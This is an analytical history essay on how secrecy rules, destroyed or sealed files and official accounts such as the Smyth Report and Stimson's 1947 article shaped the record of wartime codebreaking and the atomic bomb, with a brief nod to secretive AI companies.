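# How secrecy distorts the historical record of transformative technology programmes

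## Secrecy rules and the records they leave

Historians of a secret technology programme rarely receive the evidence in the order it was produced. The first public description is usually an authorised account, approved by the people who ran the programme. Memoirs follow, and the files may come decades later, with gaps. By then most readers have a settled idea of who did the work and why, and new evidence has to dislodge it. British and American codebreaking in the Second World War and the project that built the atomic bomb have been coming into the open for long enough to show this process in detail. The same questions now arise for the companies developing the most capable AI systems, which also do much of their work out of public view.

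The codebreakers' best-known target was Enigma, a German machine in which wired rotors and a plugboard scrambled each letter under settings that changed daily. *Solving the Enigma* (Wilcox, 2024), a history published by the US National Security Agency, describes how Polish mathematicians worked out the machine's wiring in the 1930s and shared their methods with Britain and France in July 1939. At Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking centre, Alan Turing and Gordon Welchman then designed the bombe, a machine that ran through possible rotor settings and eliminated those that did not fit a guessed piece of the message. The US Navy later built 121 bombes of its own design in Dayton, Ohio. Bletchley also attacked a teleprinter cipher that the British named Tunny, which carried messages of the German High Command. According to the illustrated history *Colossus*, British stations first intercepted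 Tunny radio messages in June 1941, and Bletchley was reading current traffic by July 1942. Bletchley's staff grew from 130 in 1939 to nearly 10,000 in 1945, according to History Hit's *The Codebreakers* (2018). Wilcox explains in a note that Ultra was the codeword on documents containing intelligence from several high-level systems, though many people think it was the name of a project against Enigma alone.

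The Manhattan Project was the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb. It cost about $2 billion and had its main sites at Los Alamos in New Mexico, Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State, as the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Secrecy Unveiled* (2014) recounts. At its peak it employed roughly 130,000 people, a workforce that Atomic Archive's *The Bomb Goes Public* compares with that of the American car industry. The public learned of it on 6 August 1945, when President Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima. The first official account, the Smyth Report, came out six days later.

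### Who can lift the secrecy, and when

A government classifies information by legally restricting it to people cleared to see it, and declassifies it by lifting all or part of that restriction. In the United States the rules rest almost entirely on presidential orders, with nuclear information the main exception, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* points out. The official who classifies a document also sets the date the restriction ends. That date can be up to 25 years ahead, and if the official sets none, the limit is ten years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* (2025). The agency that classified the document or the President can release it sooner. The Director of National Intelligence can do the same for intelligence after consulting the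 agency's head. The intelligence committees of Congress can also vote to disclose intelligence, but if the President objects, the question may go to the full chamber.

The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2010) automatically declassifies records of permanent historical value at the end of the year in which they turn 25, whether or not anyone has reviewed them. Exemptions include material that would identify a human source or help somebody develop weapons of mass destruction. In practice, declassification takes longer. The US National Archives has to send a file back to the agency that wrote it, which may send parts on to other agencies for their own reviews, and the Knight First Amendment Institute blames this process for delays of decades.

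Records can stay secret for years after officials back their release, as some of those on the attacks of 11 September 2001 did. An advisory board recommended in 2021 that the President release particular documents, President Biden ordered reviews that September, and Congress then legislated for declassification too. Some of the records still came out only on the 25th anniversary of the attacks. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Long-Sought 9/11 Records Now Declassified and Available to the Public* (2026) says this followed nearly two decades of advocacy. Officials can also use their discretion to release records. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump says Pulte can declassify ‘whatever’ he wants*, reported that the President had given one official near-total latitude to declassify. Historians therefore have to ask who chose the records in any release and what was withheld.

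Compartmentalisation means giving each worker only the information that their own task requires. Whoever runs a site can relax this practice. The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* relates that General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, wanted to keep close control of the scientists at Los Alamos, while the laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, insisted on free communication inside it. But nobody can undo the effects of compartmentalisation afterwards, because witnesses cannot recall what they never knew. The US Navy's servicewomen in Dayton, the Waves, spent eight-hour shifts soldering rotors without being told what the rotors were for. One of them, Sue Eskey, guessed that her 26 wires stood for the letters of the alphabet and kept the thought to herself. She did not know that engineers were building the bombe on the floor above. Wilcox adds that the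 engineer Robert Mumma chose the wire colours from 28 options rather than 26 to make the wiring harder for the women to remember. An oral history, meaning a recorded and preserved interview with someone who took part in or witnessed events, can be honest under these conditions and still cover only the small part of the programme that the person saw.

Britain's Official Secrets Acts restrict people as well as papers. Staff ceremonially "signed" the Act, but Green (2026) notes in *Is the National Security Act too vague?* that the statutes bound them whether they signed or not. The wartime codebreakers came under the Act of 1911. Its main successor on disclosure, the UK Parliament's *Official Secrets Act 1989* (1989), is still in force and applies to anyone who "is or has been" a member of the security and intelligence services. Such a person commits an offence by disclosing, without lawful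 authority, anything about intelligence that they learned through the job, so a retired officer needs official authorisation to publish it. The duty is lifelong, as the Home Secretary, Jack Straw, confirmed in a parliamentary exchange reproduced in *Intelligence Services* (Lewis, 2000). The Act also makes it an offence for a Crown servant to keep protected documents contrary to official duty. People who leave lawfully therefore leave without the papers, and must write any memoir largely from memory.

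Releasing secret records does not by itself free the people involved to speak about their work. After F. W. Winterbotham, a former RAF officer, published *The Ultra Secret* in 1974, an MP asked whether others could now speak. According to Hansard (1974), the official record of Parliament, the minister answered that the Act and the wartime undertakings "still apply". Britain then released Enigma and Ultra records to the public archive, and veterans who had kept their promise asked what they were allowed to say. [The Foreign Secretary replied in January 1978](#) with rules on how much they could disclose.

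Hansard (1978) records their question and his answer. Hansard (1979) records that Margaret Thatcher declined to loosen those rules, even though the first volume of the official intelligence history had just appeared. In the United States, by contrast, the government had no practical way to tell thousands of former staff that their work was no longer secret. Eskey found out nearly fifty years after the war, when she saw her own photograph in a Smithsonian exhibit while on holiday.

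British government departments must transfer records selected for preservation to the public archive by the time they are 20 years old (the limit was 30 until a transition that began in 2013). They may keep a record longer if a minister approves, on the advice of an independent council. The National Archives' *Retention* (2016) lists whole categories with standing approval, including security and intelligence material and the defence uses of atomic energy, the two fields at issue here.

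American nuclear information is under stricter rules. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* defines restricted data, a category in the Atomic Energy Act, as all information on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of nuclear material for them, and the use of that material to produce energy. Ordinary classification begins when an official decides that a document needs protecting, but within the Manhattan Project all atomic information was classified without any such decision. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* calls it "born classified". Restricted data also has no expiry date. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 42*, it stays restricted until officials, now at the Department of Energy, determine that publishing it carries no undue risk. If the data mainly concern the military use of weapons, the Defense Department must agree, and the President settles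 any dispute. Since 2013 officials have also been able to return some weapon-design information to the category after transferring it to ordinary defence classification.

A nondisclosure agreement is a contract that forbids a person to reveal an organisation's information. AI companies, like most technology firms, use them with their staff. The organisation can waive the agreement at any time, the contract may set an end date, and a court may decline to enforce it. A classified government file normally remains a public record, and the department holding it must eventually transfer it to an archive or justify keeping it. A private firm has no such duty, so once it has kept a record for as long as retention rules require, it can usually delete the record without telling anyone.

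### Five ways a record fails

Historians generally value contemporaneous records most, meaning documents made at the time of the events they describe, but sometimes nobody made one. Much of what skilled workers know is tacit knowledge, which they have gained through practice and have not written down. Small facts are lost just as easily. The Polish forerunner of the bombe was called the *bomba*, and Wilcox found three incompatible explanations of the name: an ice-cream dessert the mathematicians were eating, the lack of any better idea, and a part that fell noisily to the floor when the machine reached a solution. The last explanation may have begun as a British joke.

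Other records were destroyed. Silicon UK's *GCHQ Releases Unseen Photos Of WW2 Colossus Computer* reports that after the war the British destroyed eight of their ten Colossus machines, the electronic computers used to attack Tunny, and ordered the engineer Tommy Flowers to surrender his documentation.

A sealed record survives intact, but outsiders cannot read it. In 1945, three Bletchley codebreakers, Good, Michie and Timms, wrote *The general report on Tunny*, a full technical history of the attack on that cipher, and the government kept it classified until 2000. Private owners can also seal papers through an embargoed deposit, giving them to an archive on condition that they stay closed until a set date or event.

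Partial release usually means redaction, the removal of passages from a document. A 1959 handbook on the physics of naval reactors is available in two redacted volumes, which the Federation of American Scientists lists. Readers of a redacted document can at least see that something is missing, which they cannot do when a file has been destroyed.

Finally, a complete and accurate document can appear after people have already accepted a different account. The Manhattan Project has long had a reputation for exceptionally tight security. The intelligence and security volume of its official history, which the Department of Energy released only in 2014, records more than 1,500 leak investigations, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). People had judged the project's secrecy for almost seventy years without that figure.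 It does not prove that the security was poor, since a vigilant office will open more cases.

### Credit, decisions and errors

Priority belongs to whoever made a discovery or invention first, whether or not anyone else knew. That person may not receive public credit for it. Early in the war, Welchman devised a set of perforated sheets for finding Enigma settings. Henryk Zygalski had already invented them in Poland, and Bletchley was already cutting copies. Welchman thought of the sheets independently, but Zygalski had priority, which historians can establish only from a record of both men's work.

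Decisions are harder to preserve than inventions, because a decision includes the options people turned down and the objections they overrode. When the US Navy resolved in 1942 to build its own bombe, a British liaison officer protested, and Turing, after visiting Dayton, thought part of the design unnecessary. Wilcox takes both objections from a navy memorandum of May 1944, "History of the Bombe Project", an internal history written for the navy's own staff and not published at the time. The officer who had requested the money for the project helped write it, so it is hardly neutral, yet it preserved criticism that a public celebration might well have dropped.

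Organisations have least reason to publish their errors. Before the Polish disclosure, British analysts had failed to work out how Enigma's plugboard connected to its rotors. The connections were in alphabetical order, which the analysts had never tried. A history that began with Bletchley's successes could easily have left out this embarrassing but instructive mistake.

### When secrecy is to blame

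These distortions also occur in open research, which has its own lone-genius legends, self-serving memoirs and forgotten assistants. Goldberg (1995) observed in *Groves and the Scientists* that histories of the Manhattan Project had emphasised the scientists, especially those at Los Alamos, whereas Groves saw their work as one critical component among many. That emphasis alone does not show whether secrecy caused it. Officials may have found it easier to release physics than industrial methods, but writers may also have found brilliant physicists more interesting than plumbing and procurement.

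Comparisons can settle the question, or at least narrow it. One is between accounts of the same event written before and after a sealed source opened. If historians changed their minds because of a document they could not have seen earlier, and nothing already public would have corrected them, then the closure caused the error. Another is between secret work and similar work done openly. This is weaker for single cases, because secret programmes also tend to be large, urgent and run by the state, and any of those features might shape the record.

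The bombes show why historians should be careful about blaming secrecy for gaps in the record. The US Army and Navy each built a version. The Navy's machine ended up in museums and has a popular history, while the Army's had received no attention in the literature on Enigma until Dermot Turing described it in *The American Army Bombe*. Because both machines were secret, secrecy alone cannot explain why the Navy's became better known, unless the Army's files stayed closed longer or were harder to find.

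Historians can measure the distortion only where the secret eventually came out and enough evidence survived to contradict the earlier account. A programme that destroyed its papers thoroughly, or whose files remain closed, may look well documented because nothing has yet turned up to challenge the account it left.

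## The first official account of the atomic bomb

The United States published its first official history of the atomic bomb on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki and before Japan had surrendered. Its author, Henry DeWolf Smyth, chaired the physics department at Princeton and worked as a consultant to the Manhattan Project. Because Smyth's drafts and some of his letters to the project's leaders survive, historians can trace how the account was made unusually closely, including what officials removed and, in several cases, why.

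### Commissioning and release

In his 1962 article *Publication of the "Smyth Report"*, Smyth recalled discussing a public report in late 1943 with Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, and James Conant, a chemist and one of the project's senior administrators. General Groves commissioned him to write it in spring 1944.

The report's backers had opposite reasons for wanting it. Conant and Vannevar Bush, who coordinated American war research, thought citizens would need some basic facts before they could decide what to do about atomic energy. Groves wanted to limit what people disclosed. About half a million people had worked on the project at some point, and he feared that secrets would leak out bit by bit if nobody told them what they could discuss. In *The Smyth Report*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2017) traces this view to Hanford, where Groves had tried to ban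 all local press coverage and found that reporters who got nothing from him uncovered a good deal on their own. In his foreword, reproduced in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Smyth Report*, Groves threatened "severe penalties under the Espionage Act" for anyone who disclosed or obtained more than the report contained.

Smyth wrote the report without knowing whether it would ever be published. He began with a very full draft, expecting officials to decide later what to cut. Richard Tolman, Groves's scientific adviser, then checked the final version paragraph by paragraph. Even the title, "Atomic Bombs", was secret, and officials planned to add it with a rubber stamp just before distribution. In the rush hardly anyone used the stamp, so the long bureaucratic subtitle became the title and people called it the Smyth Report.

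British officials disliked the plan to release the account but gave way under pressure. On 9 August Truman heard the arguments for and against at the White House. According to Bush's memoir, the President said he regretted having to make such decisions, then ordered publication and ended the meeting. Journalists received the text on 11 August. Princeton University Press published a book edition in September, and its 60,000 copies sold out on the first day (Graham 2025, *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup*). The book was on the *New York Times* bestseller list from October to January. Anker (2025), in *General Groves invented the Atomic Bomb, not Oppenheimer*, reports that the first eight printings sold 127,000 copies.

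### What Smyth could print

The earliest written version of the selection rule dates from May 1945, but officials were already making cuts on similar grounds in April. A piece of information had to pass two tests.

First, it had to be worth printing, either because readers needed it to understand the project as a whole or because it had real scientific interest and would help American scientists in their work.

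Second, the information had to be safe to print. It qualified if competent scientists already knew it, or could deduce it from what they knew and the fact that the project had succeeded. It also qualified if it had no real bearing on the production of bombs, or if fifteen scientists, no more than five of them senior, could discover it within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory.

Basic nuclear physics could easily be included in the Smyth Report, because physicists around the world knew before the American project got under way in 1940 that neutrons could split uranium and that a chain reaction might follow. The metallurgy of plutonium had to be left out, since no college laboratory had any plutonium to work on. In an April 1945 letter quoted in *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (Wellerstein, 2012), Smyth told Oppenheimer that General Groves wanted to exclude the metallurgy and much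 of the chemistry because the average scientist could not do such work without materials he had no way of getting. Smyth admitted that he was unsure how to apply this criterion. Ordnance, the work of turning the material into a usable weapon, also had to be omitted, apart from a general statement of the problem.

The report is a misleading guide to who did the difficult work, because the harder a result was to obtain, and the more special plant and material it required, the less likely Smyth was to be able to print it.

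Some of the cuts removed criticism rather than technical information. Smyth had included a critical comment about the choice of the Los Alamos site in his draft, and similar comments in other chapters. He told Oppenheimer that he had expected officials to delete them, but thought it desirable to have the opinions on record somewhere. Oppenheimer sent corrections to the Los Alamos chapter, but nearly all of them concerned material that the censors then removed. The published chapter has almost nothing on the laboratory's technical work after April 1943.

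Smyth (1945) acknowledged in the preface to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* that "[s]ecrecy requirements have affected both the detailed content and general emphasis", and he denied that he had written a documented official history. But he could hardly say where the omissions were. Unlike a redacted file, his revised text had no visible gaps, so a chapter on uranium separation could look complete to readers who did not already know what was missing.

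### Who lost credit

The final Smyth Report gave only two paragraphs to Hanford, where DuPont built and ran the plutonium works. For years, some chemists and metallurgists sent Smyth angry letters about their absence from the official history. The British government, worried that its own part was missing, issued a separate account, which Princeton University Press added to the report as an appendix in November 1945. Graham also lists among the missing the women who did calculations for the bomb's mathematical models and John Johnson Gutierrez, a jack-of-all-trades whose name Los Alamos veterans remembered hearing constantly over the loudspeakers.

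Groves and Conant asked Smyth to add more names to the report because Groves feared that scientists and contractors who felt slighted would give away secrets while pressing their claims after the war. The additions may have soothed the people named, but they did little to explain to readers what a chemist or an engineer had contributed.

People whose work appeared in the report could talk about it, but everyone else had to assume that their work was still secret. A nuclear physicist could lecture and give interviews in the autumn of 1945, while a chemist from Hanford risked prosecution for describing the equivalent part of his job. Some of the Hanford chemistry stayed classified until the 1960s. In November 1945 Groves asked Tolman to draft a wider declassification policy, but reviewers had cleared only about 500 documents by the end of 1946, according to OSTI's *Smyth and Tolman Committee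 Reports*, a history from the Energy Department's technical information office. The restrictions also affected a group of physicists at the University of Pennsylvania who had never worked on the bomb but wrote a book explaining the science behind Smyth's account. One member's son, replying to Graham's article, recalls that security concerns delayed the book for two years and that officials persuaded the group to leave out a sensitive topic.

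### Where the money and the people went

Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* breaks down spending to the end of 1945. Oak Ridge, which enriched uranium, cost $1.19 billion and Hanford $390 million. Los Alamos cost $74 million, about 4 per cent of the total, and employed perhaps a couple of thousand of the project's 130,000 people.

Physicists did not dominate Los Alamos either. In August 1944 its physics divisions had about 20 per cent of the staff, compared with 22 per cent in chemistry and 28 per cent in engineering and ordnance. Wellerstein, who takes these figures from the laboratory's own history, cautions that the shares are approximate because many divisions mixed disciplines.

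Spending is a crude guide to who deserves credit, because a factory costs more than an idea regardless of which matters more. Anker runs into a similar problem with salaries. He suggests that Roger Williams, a DuPont chemist who earned $26,400 a year, might have a better claim to the bomb than Oppenheimer, who earned $10,000, though he ultimately credits Groves. Companies paid their executives more than the government paid its scientists, so the difference in pay is weak evidence of what either man contributed. Anker argues that industry deserves more attention, but he makes a small error about the companies involved. He puts Williams in charge of Kellex, the firm behind one of the uranium plants at Oak Ridge. Kellex belonged to M. W. Kellogg, not DuPont.

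Six of the thirteen chapters in Smyth's report deal with making plutonium or separating uranium, and only one with Los Alamos, so he gave production a fair amount of room. But secrecy limited how he could describe it, which distorted the account. He explained the principles of each production process as physics and said almost nothing about the practical problems that the chemists and engineers had spent the war solving.

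### From the report to the films

Rebecca Press Schwartz, whose 2008 Princeton dissertation was the first serious study of the Smyth Report, argued that the report's emphasis on physics carried over into later histories. People still associate the bomb with Oppenheimer, Fermi and Bethe, and seldom with the chemists Glenn Seaborg and George Kistiakowsky. Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986) opens with the physicist Leo Szilard on a London street. The film *Fat Man and Little Boy* (1989) is about Groves and Oppenheimer at Los Alamos, and Christopher Nolan's *Oppenheimer* (2023) brought the same laboratory to a far larger audience. Anker calls Nolan's film the latest retelling of the Smyth Report. He also counts 503 entries under Oppenheimer's name in the Library of Congress catalogue, but gives no comparable figure for Groves or DuPont.

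Smyth can only be part of the explanation. His chapter on Los Alamos was thin and impersonal, so screenwriters must have found the figure of the tormented genius elsewhere. One early source was the press statement that Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, issued on 6 August, which said the bomb's development was "largely due to" Oppenheimer's genius and leadership. Another was William Laurence, a *New York Times* reporter whom the project had hired to write articles that other newspapers could reuse or copy. Undark (2017) quotes the historian Michael Gordin, who thinks Laurence's optimism about atomic energy shaped early discussion even among people who disagreed with him. The same office produced the report and all this publicity, so their effects are hard to separate.

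Graham goes further and describes the report as an intelligence operation that spread a "falsified story". Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who works on nuclear policy, objected in a published reply that the report was accurate and was meant to show what could be discussed publicly and what had to stay secret. The documents support von Hippel. Graham writes that Bush recruited Smyth in early 1945, when the bomb was nearly ready, but Smyth dated the request to March 1944, before anyone had decided to publish anything. Still, many readers came away from the report's accurate statements with a false idea of what had been difficult.

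### Was chemistry hidden for another reason?

In April 2017 the historian of science Jimena Canales proposed a different motive in *The Atlantic*. As Wellerstein summarises her argument, the officials behind the report played down chemistry because they did not want the public to associate the bomb with the poison gas of the First World War. Smyth and Conant had both worked on chemical weapons in that war. People in the Manhattan Project had discussed radioactive poisons several times, and some of the Chicago scientists who opposed using the bomb feared that the world would see it as a prohibited kind of weapon.

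Wellerstein accepts these facts but finds nothing that connects them to the report. He has seen no one give poison gas as a reason for a cut in the plentiful files on the report's preparation. He also thinks Canales has the order of events wrong. Project officials did try to suppress or deny reports of radiation sickness, but those reports came from Japan in late August, and Smyth's text was final by 31 July. The evidence closest to supporting her is a short passage playing down contamination of the ground, which officials added when they gave the report to journalists. They seem to have been responding to a newspaper story of 8 August that said Hiroshima would stay radioactive for seventy years. Canales replied that Wellerstein's criticism had left her more convinced of her thesis, and declined to elaborate.

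The pattern of the cuts is also evidence against her explanation. Worry about poison gas would have given officials a reason to remove chemistry in particular, but they also removed metallurgy and ordnance, which nobody would associate with gas. The security rule accounts for all three cuts.

### Would physicists have got the credit anyway?

Press Schwartz attributed the report's emphasis on physics to both the security rule and Smyth's own sense of which science was interesting. Wellerstein thinks readers of her work have underrated the second reason. Oppenheimer, Compton, Fermi and Ernest Lawrence were all physicists, as was William Shurcliff, who edited the report. Wellerstein also counts Tolman as a physicist, though OSTI calls him a chemist. Even Conant, a chemist, and Bush, an electrical engineer, saw physics as the heart of the work. That view was defensible. Wellerstein points out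 that building a B-29 bomber also took every kind of engineer, but there would have been no aircraft without aerodynamics. Charles Day, a science writer commenting on Wellerstein's essay, said he would have led with the physics too, partly because fission distinguishes these weapons from ordinary bombs.

A report free of censorship would probably still have begun with nuclear physics and its discoverers, but it would also have covered ordnance, metallurgy and chemistry. Smyth, despite his professional loyalties, had included these subjects in his drafts, and his April letter shows him removing them on instructions, so secrecy clearly caused those omissions.

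The physicists' prestige is harder to assess because the bomb changed it. Popkin (2017), reporting on a meeting of the American Physical Society, cites historian Daniel Kevles's view that the project dramatically enhanced physicists' role in society. Some of the prestige that now makes the physicists' story seem natural may therefore have come from the publicity of 1945, of which the Smyth Report was the longest and most authoritative part.

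Secrecy also becomes a weaker explanation over time, because filmmakers have been able to consult the Army's official history of the Manhattan Project since 1985. The history, from the Office of the Chief of Military History, has 28 chapters, of which three come under the heading "The Bomb". Most of the rest cover production and the work that supported it, including ore, electric power, land, labour and housing.

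## Official explanations of the decision to bomb Japan

Smyth explained how the United States had built the bomb, but it was not his job to explain why the government had dropped two on cities. The first detailed answer from a senior official came in February 1947, when *Harper's Magazine* published *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb* under the name of Henry Stimson, the wartime Secretary of War. Louis Morton, writing in a U.S. Army history (1957), called it the "first authoritative explanation" of the decision. Many people still understand the decision roughly as Stimson presented it, with the United States forced to choose between the bomb and an invasion of Japan that would have killed more people.

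### Who wrote the article

James Conant, back at Harvard as its president, asked for Henry Stimson's 1947 article defending the bombing. Critics had begun to question the bombing in print during 1946, and Conant feared the effects if their doubts spread, according to *Historical Inquiry and the Public Memory*. In an account on Bunk, a website that collects historical writing, Stimson's assistant Harvey Bundy supplied a memorandum, Bundy's son McGeorge wrote most of the text, and General Groves, Conant and several other senior officials edited the draft.

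Readers of *Harper's* learned none of this. The magazine introduced Stimson as "the man who had to make the recommendation to the President", and he promised "an exact description of our thoughts and actions" drawn from the records and his own clear recollection. The editors let any newspaper reprint Stimson's article for free, though they preferred that it run in full. Time's *Least Abhorrent Choice* repeated the article's estimate of more than a million American casualties.

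Readers took Stimson's article for one man's testimony, but several people with reputations at stake had worked on the wording. Their involvement does not make the article false, since Stimson was 79 and elderly statesmen often use ghostwriters. The Stanford historian Barton Bernstein studied the episode in *Seizing the contested terrain of early nuclear history* (1993).

### The case Stimson made

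American Heritage has reprinted Stimson's full article as *Why We Used the Atomic Bomb*. Stimson began by saying that between 1941 and 1945 he never heard the President or any other responsible official suggest that the bomb should not be used. He then described the Interim Committee, a group of officials and scientists that he chaired. On 1 June 1945 it unanimously recommended using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible, without warning, against an industrial plant surrounded by houses. One member later changed his mind about the warning. Stimson wrote that the committee had "carefully considered" a detailed warning or a demonstration in an uninhabited place, but had rejected both as impractical because a bomb might fail publicly and there were very few to spare.

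He added that Japan still had about five million troops and showed no sign of accepting unconditional surrender. American forces planned to land on the southern island of Kyushu on 1 November and on the main island of Honshu in spring 1946, and expected major fighting to last until late 1946 at the earliest. He wrote that he "was informed" that this might cause more than a million casualties among American forces alone. He argued that the bomb would shock Japan's rulers into surrendering before the invasion, and called its use "our least abhorrent choice".

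Stimson's text is more candid than this outline suggests. He acknowledged that blockade and conventional bombing might have forced a surrender. He also printed his memorandum of 2 July 1945, which proposed warning Japan and suggested letting it keep its emperor. He noted that the Allies' Potsdam ultimatum of 26 July did not mention the emperor. A careful reader in 1947 could therefore find an alternative that the government had not tried. The impression that the only choice was between the bomb and an invasion comes mostly from his closing pages, where he described two nations approaching "a fight to a finish".

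### What the files showed

The nearest thing to a presidential order is a directive of 25 July 1945 from General Thomas Handy, the acting army chief of staff, to General Carl Spaatz, who commanded the strategic air forces. *Four Days in May* (Malloy 2009) points out that Stimson approved it and that Truman, though he probably discussed it, never signed this or any other order to use the bomb. Spaatz was to drop the first bomb after about 3 August on Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata or Nagasaki, and to use further bombs as soon as they were ready, so the second attack needed no new decision in Washington. Truman printed the directive in his memoirs in 1955, so historians had it fairly early, but they lacked records of the discussions that led to it.

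According to Walker's 1990 survey of the literature, *The Decision to Use the Bomb*, scholars were using the Manhattan Project's records and Stimson's full diary by the mid-1970s. Stimson had published only selected passages of the diary. In 2005 the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University, put many of the declassified documents online in Burr's *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*.

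The Interim Committee's minutes for 31 May 1945 weaken the claim of careful consideration. Members discussed a demonstration informally over lunch and continued at the start of the afternoon session. They then adopted Conant's suggestion of targeting a vital war plant "closely surrounded by workers' houses". Nobody in the room was an expert on Japan. The minutes do not record why Stimson agreed after spending weeks arguing that the air force should spare civilians.

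A separate Target Committee of air force officers and project scientists had already decided, on 28 May, to ignore the factories, which were small and lay on the edges of the cities, and to aim for the city centres. Malloy concludes that Groves, who knew this, apparently let Stimson and Conant go on believing that the target would be a particular plant. Malloy also thinks Stimson deceived himself in treating a factory ringed with workers' homes as a mainly military target.

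Malloy found no evidence that any senior American ever considered whether to use the bomb. They argued about where, when and how to use it, and each decision limited the options for the next. Stimson had said much the same in the opening pages of his account, so it is odd that readers came away believing they had agonised over whether to use the bomb or invade.

Of the official claims, Stimson's figure of a million casualties has held up least well. He gave no source for it. In his memorandum of 2 July, he warned of a "very long, costly, and arduous struggle" but gave no number. Walker reports that Rufus Miles, in 1985, found no wartime estimate above 20,000 American deaths, and that Bernstein, using newly opened records a year later, found a worst case of 46,000. Both men were testing Truman's later claim that the bomb saved half a million American lives. Stimson's figure is not directly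 comparable, because casualties include the wounded and missing. If the wounded outnumbered the dead by three or four to one, 46,000 deaths would mean about 200,000 casualties, still far short of a million.

Casualty estimates also depended on which operation they covered. An article in The New York Review of Books gave 31,000 initial casualties for the Kyushu landing, but between 500,000 and a million for a full invasion. Fear of terrible losses predated Hiroshima. In May 1945, former president Herbert Hoover warned Stimson that an invasion would be disastrous. Stimson may well have been genuinely alarmed, even though his number did not come from military planners.

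Some critics of the official account go too far in rejecting it. History News Network's *Why Americans Have Been Duped over the Use of the Atomic Bomb* calls the article "a pack of lies" and asserts that Truman had abandoned the invasion by early July, but Stimson told him in a memorandum of 2 July that the first landing was authorised and that preparations were under way.

### The scientists who objected

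On 11 June 1945 a group of scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, sent Stimson a report arguing against a surprise attack. They wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb to representatives of the United Nations "on the desert or a barren island" and then give Japan an ultimatum. They said the government should consider using the bomb against Japan only if Japan refused and the United Nations and American public opinion approved. They warned that after a surprise attack, other countries would hardly trust an American proposal to ban such weapons.

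CERN Courier describes the Franck Report as top secret and declassified only years later, but Morton's footnotes cite a text printed in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on 1 May 1946. Officials may have cleared a version for print before they released the original file. Secrecy kept the report out of public discussion for almost nine months after Hiroshima, but it was public by the time Stimson's *Harper's* article appeared. Stimson still referred only to an unnamed memorandum that "questioned using the bomb at all". He quoted at length from four eminent physicists, Oppenheimer among them, who had seen "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

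In *Szilard petition, July 17, 1945*, the physicist Leo Szilard and 69 co-signers asked President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused surrender terms that the Allies had published in detail. Even then, they wanted him to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding. Szilard gave the petition to Arthur Compton, who sent it to Groves through Groves's deputy, Kenneth Nichols. According to the Nuclear Museum, Groves held it until August, when Stimson's assistant filed it as "Secret". Neither Stimson nor Truman saw it.

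Meanwhile, Groves was looking for grounds to act against Szilard. In a letter reproduced in *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*, he asked Churchill's science adviser about a meeting Szilard had requested in 1943, hoping to learn whether Szilard had mentioned anything secret. Szilard's note circulating an earlier version of his petition, *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, has a declassification stamp dated 3 November 1961.

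This handling misled even the army's own historian. Morton wrote in 1957 that 64 Chicago scientists had sent a petition "directly to the President", and that the opponents' arguments "had been considered and rejected". His readers would have assumed that Truman knew of the petition and overruled it. Morton also described a poll of more than 150 Chicago scientists in which about two thirds favoured a preliminary demonstration. That majority is ambiguous because it combined scientists who wanted the demonstration in an uninhabited place with others who wanted it on a military target.

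Bernstein (2005) observes in *Why We Dropped the Bomb* that Truman's defence of the bombing met little mainstream criticism while he was in office. Hidden dissent can explain only part of this, because most Americans were glad the war was over, and criticism remained limited even after the Franck Report was published.

### Why the United States used the bomb

In the orthodox reading, which follows Stimson, American leaders used the bomb to end the war quickly and save lives, and they had good reason to think Japan would fight on. Herbert Feis, the first historian to study the question extensively using primary sources, defended the bombing in 1961 even though he thought Japan would have surrendered within months without it. He believed policymakers sincerely expected to save "probably tens of thousands" of American lives. In 1965 Gar Alperovitz used newly opened sources to argue that the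 main purpose was to impress the Soviet Union. Few historians accepted his argument in full, but most came to agree that officials had the Soviet Union in mind.

Bernstein partly agrees with both sides. He did more than most to discredit the half-million figure, yet he thinks the chief aim was to end the war and save American lives, and that any diplomatic gain over the Soviets was "a bonus". He examined five alternatives: waiting for the Soviet Union to attack Japan, demonstrating the bomb, softening the surrender terms, following up Japanese peace feelers, and continuing the blockade and conventional bombing. He doubts that any one of them would have ended the war as quickly, and thinks even a combination might not have ended it before 1 November.

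More documents did not always settle the argument. Historians on different sides have each found passages to quote in Truman's notes from the Potsdam Conference, which appeared in 1980, and his letters to his wife, which appeared in 1983. After Stalin promised a mid-August attack on Japan, Truman wrote "Fini Japs when that comes about", as if he thought the bomb unnecessary. The next day he told his wife that the war would now end a year sooner, which implies that he had expected it to last well into 1946. He also predicted that Japan would surrender before the Soviets entered the war, once the bomb appeared over its homeland.

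The orthodox case still has able defenders. Shermer (2026), in *Götterdämmerung in Japan*, endorses the phrase "least abhorrent choice" and reports that James M. Scott does too in his book *Empire of Ashes*. A review of that book, Engelsberg Ideas' *Truman's impossible atomic calculus* (2026), stresses Japan's stubbornness even when it faced annihilation. These arguments are relevant to whether the bombing was justified, but they do not establish whether Truman compared the options and chose one, because a policy can turn out better than the alternatives without anyone having compared them.

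### What Truman understood

Wellerstein (2025), in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, argues that Truman took no part in the decision to use the bomb and misunderstood the one major decision he did make. Truman inherited a project that was already running without the president's direction, and he let his subordinates continue it. His first full briefing, on 25 April 1945, lasted no more than 45 minutes and included a 23-page report from Groves. Groves later recalled Truman complaining that he did not like to read papers.

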